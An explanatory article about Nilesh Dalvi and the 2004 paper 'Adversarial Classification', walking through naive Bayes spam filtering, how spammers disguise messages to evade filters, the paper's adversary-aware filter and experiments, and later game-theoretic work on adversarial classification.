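# Nilesh Dalvi and the 2004 paper "Adversarial Classification"

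## Who is Nilesh Dalvi, and what problem did his 2004 paper address?

Nilesh Dalvi is a computer scientist and software engineer. He is known in machine learning mainly for a paper he wrote with four colleagues as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. It concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input to a class such as spam or legitimate mail, when the inputs come from someone who wants the program to get them wrong. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and an adversary, the spammer, who rewrites messages to get them past it. They then built a filter that allows for the rewriting.

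Attacks on learning systems have since become a research field of their own, adversarial machine learning, and the paper was an early attempt to put such an attack into mathematics. Its second author, Pedro Domingos, won the 2014 Innovation Award of the KDD data mining community, and "adversarial learning" was one of four areas in the citation. In its announcement UW CSE (2014), the university's computer science and engineering department, credited Domingos with pioneering the area and gave spam filtering as one of its uses. (A department praising its own professor is not a neutral judge, but the citation came from KDD.)

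### Career and database research

Dalvi earned his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay in 2001. He then moved to Seattle for a doctorate under Dan Suciu, a database researcher, and finished it in 2007. He worked at Yahoo! Research and Facebook before co-founding Trooly, a background-check startup. UW CSE wrote in 2014 that Trooly was founded "this past December", which would be December 2013, but Vanian (2017), in *Airbnb to Buy a Startup That Does Background Checks*, gave the year as 2014.

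Dalvi was chief science officer of Trooly, according to Quartz. Trooly's software combed search engines, public records and social media for information about a person and estimated how likely that person was to cause trouble. Airbnb, a customer since 2015, bought the 16-person company in June 2017. Dalvi later led Airbnb's Trust Infrastructure group, and he has also been chief technology officer of Fiddler AI, which monitors machine learning models. Glean, which sells AI search and assistants to businesses, lists him as a software engineer on a page with a 2026 copyright notice. He does not appear to have commented publicly on AI safety or the legacy of the 2004 paper.

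Dalvi's biography at Glean mentions two database prizes but not the spam paper, which fairly reflects the focus of his research. The University of Washington lists twenty entries for his work with Suciu between 2004 and 2010, most of them on probabilistic databases. Unlike an ordinary database, a probabilistic one gives each record a probability of being true, which suits data that a program has scraped from the web or merged from sources that disagree. In his talk *Managing Uncertainty Using Probabilistic Databases*, Dalvi named the main challenge as query evaluation, which means working out how probable each answer to a question is when the records are uncertain.

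In another 2004 paper, *Efficient Query Evaluation on Probabilistic Databases*, Dalvi and Suciu showed that the obvious method of combining probabilities step by step, as if all intermediate results were independent, often gives wrong answers. In their small example, it gives 0.636 instead of the correct 0.54 because two intermediate results depend on the same uncertain record. They developed a way to find an order of steps that produces the right answer, and proved that for some queries no such order exists and exact evaluation is intractable.

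The paper won the ten-year best paper award of VLDB, one of the main database conferences, in 2014. Dalvi's dissertation had already earned an honorable mention for the 2008 doctoral award of SIGMOD, a professional society for database research, according to SIGMOD Record's *SIGMOD Officers, Committees, and Awardees* (2008). The spam paper looks like a side project compared with this database work.

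### Spam filtering before the paper

The first spam filters looked for keywords such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), these filters blocked some legitimate mail that contained such words, and spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". People then had to write new rules by hand.

Statistical filters seemed likely to take over that chore. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained a program to recognize junk from 1,538 messages that people had already sorted, then tested it on 251 that arrived later. Their best version caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail, and they argued that the technology was ready for use.

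The approach became popular in August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam*, an essay about a filter he had built for his own inbox. Graham (2002) reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

Most of these filters used some version of naive Bayes, the classifier that Dalvi and colleagues also chose. It classifies a message by its features, which are whatever the filter measures about the message. In the simplest design, each feature is the presence or absence of one vocabulary word. Features can also be more specific. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham counted "free" in a subject line separately from "free" in the body, and found that the first indicated spam with 98% probability and the second with only 65%. The filter estimates its probabilities from a training set of messages already sorted into spam and non-spam,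 and its makers check it on a test set of messages not used in training.

For each word, training consists of counting. How often does the word occur in spam, and how often in legitimate mail? The logarithm of the ratio between those two rates is the word's contribution, positive if the word points to spam and negative if it points the other way. Naive Bayes adds up the contributions, together with a starting term for how common spam is overall:

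$$\log \frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log \frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Here x is the message and x_i is its i-th feature. The left-hand side is the message's log odds, the logarithm of the probability that it is spam divided by the probability that it is legitimate. The filter blocks the message if the log odds exceed some threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class, so it counts "money" and "back" as two separate pieces of evidence even though they often appear together. The same assumption produced 0.636 in the database example. It does less harm here because a filter can put a message on the right side of the threshold even when its probability estimate is far off.

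The lecture slides of Battista Biggio, who studies the security of machine learning, include an example email that reads "Buy Viagra!" and give "buy" a weight of 1 and "viagra" a weight of 5. If we treat these weights as contributions to the log odds of spam (in natural logarithms, ignoring absent words), a weight of 5 means that the word is about 150 times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the log odds add up to 6, a 99.75% probability of spam. Graham's filter blocked anything above 90%, or about 2.2 in log odds, so at that threshold the message goes to the spam folder.

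Now the spammer adds the words "conference" and "meeting", which have weights of −2 and −3 on the slide. The total falls to 1, which is a 73% probability, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. Or he could leave out the extra words and write "v.ia.g.ra". The filter has no count for that string, so the 5 disappears and the total is again 1, from the word "buy".

Both edits produce a false negative, which is spam that the filter lets through. A false positive is legitimate mail that the filter blocks. Nearly everyone who worked on spam considered false positives far worse, since missing a job offer does more harm than glancing at an advertisement. Sahami and colleagues therefore blocked a message only if its probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%, or about 6.9 in log odds. Raising the threshold to avoid false positives also makes the filter easier to evade, and at this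 threshold the original "Buy Viagra!" would have got through without any disguise.

The trade-off also appears in real mail that nobody has tampered with. Dalvi and colleagues ran naive Bayes on Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. When they set the penalty for a false positive at 10 times that for a false negative, the filter made 2 false positives and 94 false negatives. At 1,000 times, it made 1 false positive and 165 false negatives.

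### Why drift is the wrong description

Graham wrote that anyone who proposes a filter has to explain how it would fare if spammers knew exactly how it worked. To get past his, he argued, spammers would have to make their mail look like the recipient's ordinary mail, which is difficult for a sales pitch. Each user's filter would also learn from that user's own mail, so spammers would have no single filter to test their messages against. And Bayesian filters, he wrote, "evolve with the spam". Once "V1agra" starts appearing, the filter learns to treat it as stronger evidence of spam than the normal spelling.

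These are decent arguments, and the one about personal filters is probably the best. But Graham's essay also describes a spam that got through because it happened to be full of words from his real email, such as "perl", "python" and the name of his friend Morris. He took some comfort from this, since the same message would probably not have got past the filter of anyone who didn't write about programming languages.

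Within about a year, spammers were doing the same thing on purpose, with more general vocabulary. In 2003, Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* described messages with common English words added to confuse Bayesian filters, and other words split by stray punctuation or invisible formatting code. Some filters responded by removing the punctuation and treating it as a further sign of spam, and Fawcett expected spammers to find ways around later defenses too. Daniel Lowd, who worked on the problem at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2004, also describes adding "good words" as a common technique.

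Machine learning researchers already used the term "concept drift" for changes in data after training, and they had methods for dealing with it. Spam drifts in this way. In a 2002 archive that Fawcett analyzed, the words "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged in the same week as a money-transfer scam spread, and "christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, spammers sent a burst of advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and most of the vocabulary peculiar to these advertisements soon lost its predictive value. A learner that keeps retraining on recent mail can follow such changes reasonably well. The drift paper that *Adversarial Classification* cites presents one of these methods, which Domingos and two co-authors published in 2001.

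Fawcett also counted the spammers' tricks as a separate cause of drift. Dalvi and colleagues thought this was a mistake. In their introduction, they explain that drift methods allow the data to change over time but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself".

Under pure drift, changing the filter doesn't affect the incoming spam. The Iraq cards would have gone on sale whatever software people were running, so an engineer can compare several filters on last month's mail, pick the best one, and expect it to do about as well next month, minus some decay. An adversary, however, changes the spam in response to the filter. The spammer adds "conference" and "meeting" to the bottom of the Viagra advertisement only because this filter gives those words large negative weights, and would add other words if the weights were different.

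A good test score may therefore mean very little. Sahami and colleagues tested on messages that arrived after the training messages, which is the right precaution against drift but doesn't protect against spammers reacting to the filter, because the people who sent the test messages had never encountered it. Learning theory usually assumes that training and test data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption fails when the filter goes into service and spammers start to probe it.

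Retraining still helps, and Graham was right that a filter can pick up "V1agra" by itself. But the filter learns each trick only after it has worked for a while, and spammers can then study the retrained filter. If spammers pad enough messages with the word "meeting", retraining also weakens "meeting" as evidence that a message is legitimate, so legitimate mail that depended on it becomes more likely to be marked as spam.

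Dalvi and colleagues wrote that, in practice, people rebuilt their classifiers by hand every time performance fell. They saw the same cycle in credit fraud, in computer intrusion and in web search, where site owners manipulated their pages to rise in the rankings and search engines changed their formulas to push them back down. Researchers in several of these areas had noticed that opponents adapted, but Dalvi and colleagues knew of no systematic method for dealing with this. They offered their own method as a first step towards automating the repairs, and added that complete automation would never be possible.

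## How does the paper's filter anticipate the spammer?

Dalvi and colleagues reduce the arms race to a single round of three moves. First, someone trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on mail that no spammer has tampered with. The spammer then works out his best response, the rewriting that benefits him most given how the filter works. Finally, the filter's owner switches to an adversary-aware classifier, a filter that allows for exactly this rewriting. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this a "forward myopic" version of the full game, in which each side responds to the previous move and ignores the next one.

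### Utilities and assumptions

In the spam experiments, the filter scores 1 for every message it classifies correctly and −1 for every spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment, for every legitimate message it blocks. The general model also penalizes the filter for measuring features. That penalty would matter in counter-terrorism, where learning another fact about a person can require staff and expensive equipment. Checking an email for a word takes almost no computation, so the experiments don't test this part of the model.

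These scores determine the blocking threshold. Write U(block, spam) for the score from blocking a spam message, and so on. Blocking has the higher expected score when

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} > \frac{U(\text{pass, legitimate})-U(\text{block, legitimate})}{U(\text{block, spam})-U(\text{pass, spam})} = \frac{1-(-10)}{1-(-1)} = 5.5$$

When the penalty for a false positive is 10, the filter blocks a message if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. At penalties of 100 and 1,000, the odds must exceed 50.5 and 500.5 to 1. A message's gap is its log odds minus the natural logarithm of the threshold. "Buy Viagra!" has log odds of 6, so its gap at the lowest threshold is 6 minus 1.7, or 4.3.

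The spammer earns 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that the filter blocks. Each change he makes reduces that gain, because a rewritten advertisement may sell less. If every disguise that would fool the filter would lose him more than 20, he sends the message as it is. He can't alter legitimate mail, which other people write.

The paper assumes that each side knows all of the other's parameters. The spammer knows the filter's word list and probabilities, and the filter's owner knows what each word change costs the spammer. The spammer also believes that he faces a plain naive Bayes filter that makes no allowance for him. Dalvi and colleagues concede that full knowledge is unlikely, though they think each side could usually make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption unrealistic. For the last move, the filter's owner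 assumes that the spammer always plays his best response, and that changing a word in two steps never costs less than changing it in one.

### The cheapest disguise

To get a blocked message through, the spammer has to lower its log odds by at least the gap. Dalvi and colleagues call the cheapest way of doing so the minimum cost camouflage, and they write the search for it as an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers:

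$$\min \sum_i\sum_{x_i'} W_i(x_i,x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\sum_{x_i'} \Delta_{i,x_i'}\,\delta_{i,x_i'} \ge \text{gap}(x),\qquad \sum_{x_i'}\delta_{i,x_i'}\le 1 \text{ for each } i,\qquad \delta_{i,x_i'}\in\{0,1\}$$

Here δ is 1 if the spammer changes feature i from x_i to x_i′ and 0 if he doesn't. W is the cost of that change, and Δ is how much it lowers the log odds. The first constraint requires the changes to bring the log odds down to the threshold, and the second allows at most one new value per feature.

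Suppose the gap is 5, a delivered message is worth 6 to the spammer, and he has three changes to choose from:

| Change | Lowers log odds by | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The minimum cost camouflage is B and C, which together lower the log odds by exactly 5 at a cost of 4, leaving the spammer with a net gain of 2. The obvious approach of taking the best value for money first would select B and then A, which lower the log odds by 7 but cost 5.

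The spammer must make each change in full or not at all, so even a change that lowers the log odds a lot for its cost can lower them more than he needs. His choice is a version of the knapsack problem. In the standard problem, someone packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity, whereas the spammer wants to reach a minimum reduction in log odds at the lowest total cost. Morales and Martínez (2019), in *Analysis of Divide & Conquer strategies for the 0-1 Minimization Knapsack Problem*, show how to convert one version into the other by choosing which items to leave out. In the example, all three changes would cost 7 and lower the log odds by 9, which is 4 more than necessary. The spammer can therefore drop the set of changes with the highest total cost, as long as they are worth no more than 4 in log odds. A is worth exactly 4, and dropping it reduces the cost by 3. Dropping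 B and C would reduce the cost by 4, but together they are worth 5, which is too much. He therefore drops A and makes changes B and C.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues get around this by rounding the log odds to whole numbers on some scale and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by at least w using only the first i features. If each feature has a single possible change, with cost c_i and reduction d_i, then

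$$F(i,w)=\min\big\{F(i-1,w),\; c_i+F(i-1,\,w-d_i)\big\}$$

The cost is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if features run out first. In the example, the last feature offers change C. Without C, the spammer needs both A and B, at a cost of 5. Using C costs 2 and leaves a reduction of 3 still to be made, which B provides at a cost of 2. The total is 4, which is the right answer.

The program stores each intermediate result, so it never solves the same subproblem twice. Its running time is proportional to the rounded gap times the number of possible feature values. Rounding to a finer scale makes the answer more accurate but slows the search.

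Some messages don't need a search. If success were worth only 3, the spammer could see that this one was hopeless, because even at B's rate of 1.5 per unit of cost, a cost of 3 would give a reduction of only 4.5. He would send the message unchanged, and the filter would catch it. The paper uses the same test to skip messages too far above the threshold.

### The filter's reply

The spammer's rewriting changes only one of the quantities in the filter's calculation. Legitimate mail looks the same as before, and spam is as common as before. What changes is how probable a particular message is, given that it is spam. If A(x) is the message that the spammer sends when he starts from x, the corrected probability is

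$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x\neq x',\;A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})\;+\;I(x')\,P(x'\mid\text{spam})$$

The sum adds the probabilities of every original message that the spammer would have rewritten into x′, the message that arrived. The last term covers the possibility that x′ is the original and he sent it unchanged. I(x′) is 1 if he would have left x′ unchanged, either because naive Bayes passes it anyway or because a disguise would cost too much, and 0 otherwise. The filter then applies the same threshold as before.

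To continue the example, let A, B and C each stand for adding a word. A message contains words B and C but not A, and the spammer could not have added any of its other words. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common and the threshold is even odds. The message has a probability of 0.001 under each class, so it is exactly on the threshold and naive Bayes lets it through.

The spammer could have started with the same message without word B, without word C, or without either. Word B occurs in half of all spam, so the version without B is as probable in spam as the message that arrived, at 0.001. Word C occurs in 40% of spam and is missing from 60%, so the version without C has a probability of 0.0015, as does the version without either word. The spammer would have turned each of these into the message that arrived, because adding the missing words is his easiest way past naive Bayes.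 The three originals add 0.004 to the message's own 0.001, for a total of 0.005, against 0.001 for legitimate mail. The odds are therefore 5 to 1 that the message is spam, and the filter blocks it.

The correction is usually larger than this with real mail. Words that make a message look legitimate tend to be rare in spam. If a word occurs in only 1% of spam, deleting it makes the message 99 times as probable.

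When a message has many added words, the filter has too many combinations to check. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if the spammer would turn x into x′ by making several changes, he would also turn any version of x that already has some of those changes into x′. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time and add up only those originals, which gives a lower bound on the full sum. In the example, the bound is 0.001 + 0.0015 = 0.0025. Adding the message's own 0.001 already gives a ratio of 3.5 to 1, so the filter can block the message without checking the third original. The experiments used this lower bound throughout.

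Anyone who implements the method from the paper should know that two of its formulas appear to be misprinted:

- Algorithm 3, which makes the final decision, scores a blocked legitimate message with the utility of a missed spam message. Taken literally, this would fix the threshold at even odds whatever a false positive cost. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, restates the rule with the right utility.
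- Theorem 5.4 also gives an upper bound on the sum, but the printed version lacks a factor of P(x′ | spam). In the example it comes to 4, which is no use as a bound on a probability. Multiplying by the missing 0.001 gives 0.004, the exact sum.

The filter treats a message with legitimate-sounding words as suspect only if it scores slightly below the spam threshold. Each change is a burden to the spammer, so he makes only the ones he needs, and undoing any one of them would push the message back over the threshold. A linguist's email full of ordinary linguistics lies far below the threshold, so the filter lets it through.

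### The experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter mainly on Ling-Spam, and they say the linguistics list had received its 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues, who built the collection, write instead in *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* that the list was moderated and therefore free of spam, and that the spam came from the first author's own mail. They also warn that the legitimate messages cover fewer topics than most people's email, which probably makes them easier to tell from spam.

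The tests used ten-fold cross-validation. The experimenters split the messages into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. No real spammer took part. A program computed the best response for each spam message in the test set, under three sets of rules:

- **Add words.** The spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each, so the 20 he earns from a delivered message pays for up to 20 of them. All words cost the same, so he can simply add the most legitimate-looking ones first.
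- **Add length.** He pays 0.1 per character, which allows 200 characters. Short words are now cheaper, and he faces the full knapsack problem.
- **Synonyms.** He can replace a word only with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, at a cost of 1 per replacement. This stands for a spammer who wants to keep his meaning.

The table gives the number of spam messages missed, followed by the number of legitimate messages blocked, for each false-positive cost.

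| Filter and attack | Cost 10 | Cost 100 | Cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, add words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| New filter, add words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, add length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| New filter, add length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
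| New filter, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

When the spammer added words, naive Bayes let all 481 spam messages through. At a false-positive cost of 10, the new filter missed only 93, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed before the attack, and blocked no legitimate mail. Using synonyms gave the spammer fewer options, and naive Bayes still caught 73 messages, but the new filter did worse than it had against added words, missing 164. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower bound may be the reason, since swapping one synonym back may change a message's probability much less than deleting a rare word.

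The filter's and the spammer's calculations took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average, except for the spammer's search under the add-length rules, which took about 500. On a second collection, which had 642 legitimate and 789 spam messages, the attack pushed naive Bayes's average score below zero, but the new filter still caught a large percentage of the spam.

The near-complete recovery from added words is less surprising given that the program disguising the spam and the filter detecting it used the same rule, the same costs for adding words and the same word probabilities. Before the attack, naive Bayes caught 387 of the 481 spam messages at the lowest false-positive cost. The spammer disguised those 387 and left the other 94 alone, since they were already getting through. The new filter caught 388, so it apparently detected nearly all the disguised messages.

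The spammer also never reacts to the new filter. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, points out that he bases his strategy on naive Bayes even though he now faces a different filter. If he knew about the change, he could often beat the new filter by adding a couple more words than he needed. Undoing any one addition would then leave the message below the threshold, so the filter would no longer count it as possible camouflage. Repeated play, in which the spammer can respond, is a harder problem.

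The drop in false positives comes from the I(x′) term. When a legitimate message looks like spam and a spammer could feasibly have disguised it, the filter treats it as legitimate, because a real spammer would have disguised it. At a false-positive cost of 1,000, the counts in the table give naive Bayes an average score of 0.54 per message before any attack, and the new filter 0.89 under the add-words attack. Almost all of the difference comes from one legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked.

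Because it would be worthwhile for the spammer to disguise all 387 messages that naive Bayes caught, the same term would make the formula let every one of them through if he sent them unaltered. The paper reports no test of the new filter on unaltered spam.

Later experiments confirm that this kind of filter depends on predicting the spammer correctly. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) compared a filter that treats the spammer's beliefs as known exactly with one that allows for uncertainty about them. The two performed about equally well when the simulated spammer behaved as expected. As his beliefs moved away from the assumed values, the first filter lost more accuracy than the second.

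## What happens when filter and spammer keep adapting?

Dalvi and colleagues also ran a short experiment in which both sides keep adapting. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes copy of the filter he has just faced, using that round's messages and the labels the filter gave them. He then disguises his original spam to get past the copy. The filter's owner works out the best response to this disguise, and the new filter's labels become training data for the next copy. Having the spammer always assume naive Bayes is a simplification, but the copies performed about as well as the filters they imitated.

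When the spammer added words to Ling-Spam emails, the adversary-aware filter did better than naive Bayes in every round. Its lead was largest when the penalty for a false positive was 1,000. But the game never settled, and the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values.

The spammer's choice of words explains this. Suppose "conference" and "meeting" are the most innocent words at first. He adds them to his spam, and the next copy of the filter, trained on that mail, no longer treats them as innocent. He then replaces them with "grammar" and "syllabus". Now "conference" appears in legitimate mail but hardly ever in spam, so the following copy gives it a strongly negative weight again, and he goes back to using it. Each copy is trained on only one round of mail, which probably makes the swings worse. With several rounds of training data, both pairs of words would look suspicious.

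### Why no fixed choice is stable

A game has settled when it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state one theorem about this, Theorem 2.1, but omit the proof for lack of space. It covers a simplified game in which turning one message into another either has a cost of 1 for the spammer or is impossible. Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, which a computer can find in time polynomial in the number of possible messages.

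John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random, so the existence of one here is not surprising. The speed is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that checks for 20 words distinguishes over a million possible messages, and each further word doubles the number.

Dalvi and colleagues did not pursue equilibrium further. They wrote that to compute one, the players would need to know the exact probability of every possible message, which neither does. The number of possible filters is also enormous. A filter decides whether to block or pass each possible message, so a vocabulary of just five words gives 32 possible messages and about 4.3 billion possible filters. Finally, an equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic here, and standard game theory gives no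 guidance on what to do if he doesn't.

A small game shows why the cycling happens. The spammer uses one of two tricks. The filter can check for only one, because checking for both would block too much legitimate mail. It catches the spammer if it checks for the trick he uses and misses him otherwise.

If the filter checks for trick 1, the spammer should use trick 2. The filter should then check for trick 2, so the spammer should go back to trick 1, and so on. In each of the four pairs of fixed choices, one side would do better by switching.

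A filter therefore catches nothing if it makes a fixed choice that the spammer knows. Suppose instead that it checks for trick 1 with probability p, and that the spammer knows p but not the outcome of each draw. Trick 1 fails with probability p and trick 2 with probability 1 − p, so he uses whichever fails less often. At p = 0.9 the filter catches 10% of his spam. At p = 0.5 it catches half, which is the best it can do. The spammer must also use each trick half the time, since the filter could exploit any preference, and this pair of strategies is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

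Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found that the defender must randomise at equilibrium, as in this toy game, even when she may choose any classifier. In their game, the attacker keeps his reward if she detects him but loses future income. The maker of a malicious app, for example, keeps the money from sales made before the app store removes it. The defender should choose at random among a few simple rules, each of which flags any attack worth more to the attacker than a set limit. The attacker should imitate ordinary users, but only in the patterns of behaviour that bring him the most reward.

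### If the filter commits first

Most spam filters are deterministic, however, and spammers can probe them with test messages. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other sees the commitment before responding. Here the filter commits first. Unlike in the example where a filter announces its choice and catches nothing, a sender in this model can change a message a little or a lot, and the penalty grows with the size of the change.

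The filter gives each message a spam score w·x, where w is its list of weights, and blocks the message if the score is positive. In the version used in the experiments, its problem is

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell_F(w\cdot\tilde x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_F}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{where the } \tilde x_i \text{ minimize}\quad \frac1n\sum_i \ell_S(w\cdot\tilde x_i)+\frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_i\lVert\tilde x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

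Here x_i is the i-th training message, x̃_i is its rewritten version and y_i is its true class. The filter's loss ℓ_F penalizes errors, and the senders' loss ℓ_S rises with the spam score. The parameters ρ_F and ρ_S set the penalties for large weights and for rewriting, respectively. Honest and dishonest senders count as a single player because they all want their mail delivered.

This is a two-level optimization, because every candidate w requires solving the senders' problem before anyone can evaluate it. Such problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer's main theorem gives a case in which the two levels collapse into one. The senders' loss must be smooth and convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the spam score rises, and senders must be free to move a message anywhere in the space of features. They then have exactly one best reply, which is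 to shift each message directly against the filter's weights:

$$\tilde x_i = x_i-\frac{\ell_S'(w\cdot\tilde x_i)}{\rho_S}\,w$$

Suppose the senders' loss is the spam score, the filter has weights 1 and 2, and ρ_S is 10. Every score then falls by (1² + 2²)/10 = 0.5 when the senders rewrite their messages. An ordinary support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, is trained to give scores of at least 1 to spam and at most −1 to legitimate mail. The game version is trained towards 1.5 and −0.5, so that the scores meet the ordinary targets after the rewriting. Larger weights would let senders gain more from each change, which is another reason to keep the weights small. With other losses, the shift differs from message to message, and standard software finds only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

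Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in each of four collections, and tested them on the later mail in order of arrival. They divided each collection's later mail into 20 stretches, giving 80 comparisons between any two methods. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It was significantly better than logistic regression, another standard linear classifier, in 57 and worse in 5.

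These tests used mail from real senders, an improvement on the simulated spammer of 2004. But the senders had never encountered these filters, as in the test by Sahami and colleagues. The results show that planning for an adversary helped as real spam changed, but they can't show that spammers would have responded to the filters as the model predicts.

### If both move at once

Spammers may also have to design a campaign without knowing which filter will screen it. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2011 preprint, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2012) keeps the same two cost functions but has both players move simultaneously. The solution is now a Nash equilibrium, in which the weights minimize the filter's cost given the rewritten messages, and the rewritten messages minimize the senders' cost given the weights.

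If there is more than one such equilibrium, a filter from one may do arbitrarily badly against spam from another. Similarly, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but two drivers who pick different ones can collide.

The main theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if both losses are smooth and convex with the same curvature, the possible moves form a bounded set without gaps, and changes are expensive enough for both players. For the logistic version with all messages weighted equally, the last condition is just

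$$\rho_F\,\rho_S\ge 1$$

If messages are easy to rewrite, the filter needs a heavier penalty on its weights. These conditions exclude the two-trick game, where the spammer has to jump from one trick to the other. They also exclude the 2004 paper's all-or-nothing word changes, so a rewritten message in this model may contain a third of a word.

Brückner and Scheffer published an earlier version of the theorem, without the condition on the product of the two prices, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* in 2009. In 2010 Christian Kanzow found a mistake in its proof, which had split a matrix into two well-behaved parts and assumed that their sum was also well behaved. He then joined them as an author of the corrected version. In their experiments, runs from different starting points always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and still did when the product was too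 small by a factor of up to 4. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

In one test, Brückner and colleagues had a simulated sender play the equilibrium strategy. On mail from an email provider, this attack reduced the F-measure of logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912, while the equilibrium version scored 0.924 without the attack and 0.925 with it. The equilibrium version therefore scored 0.033 lower on unaltered mail and 0.013 higher under attack, so which filter is better depends on how often the attack happens. The trade-off was much more favorable on a collection of mailing lists, where the equilibrium version scored 0.003 lower on unaltered mail and 0.018 higher under attack.

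They also tested the filters on real mail in order of arrival. The equilibrium support vector machine won 65 comparisons against the ordinary one and lost 2. Equilibrium logistic regression won 59 against its ordinary counterpart and lost 5. The equilibrium filters gained little on a collection whose messages all came from a few months of 2007, presumably because the spam had little time to change. Their advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and they could take up to 150 times as long to train.

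Brückner and Scheffer's best Stackelberg filter did better than the 2009 equilibrium filter in 16 comparisons and worse in 14, which doesn't settle which order of moves is more realistic. They argue for the Stackelberg version mostly on theoretical grounds. Playing a Nash equilibrium is safe only if there is just one, the spammer also plays it, and he knows nothing about the filter before he writes his messages. The last condition fails if he sends test messages first.

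Both games also need a value for ρ_S, the penalty for rewriting, which may be impossible to estimate from the data. Brückner and colleagues tried to tune it on the newest mail they had before the test period, but changing it barely affected the results on that mail, while it considerably affected those on the later test mail. They settled on one fixed value for each method.

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, restored randomization to this simultaneous game. Each player chooses a probability distribution and draws a filter or a rewriting from it. A spammer who doesn't know which filter he faces has to make more changes to have the same chance of getting through. In tests on spam, malicious PDF files and handwritten digits, the randomized filters gave a better trade-off between detections and false alarms than earlier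 secure classifiers, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in the model.

### Choosing features by how they hold up

Kantarcioglu and colleagues used equilibrium to judge whether a given set of features was worth using once both sides had finished adapting, rather than to train a better filter. A feature that separates spam from legitimate mail very well today may be useless a year later because spammers can easily fake it.

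In their game, the adversary first chooses how to transform his bad items. The defender then sees the result and builds the best classifier for it. The adversary earns 1 for each item that gets past the classifier, minus a penalty proportional to how much he altered it. They searched for his best transformation by computer, estimating the payoff of each candidate from random samples.

Their tests used simulated data with six numerical features. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, 19% of the bad items passed if the adversary changed nothing, and 49.5% passed if it could change them without penalty. When a false positive counted ten times as much as a false negative, 61% passed without changes and 98% with them, which made the classifier almost worthless. With even a modest penalty for changes, the adversary gained hardly anything by making them.

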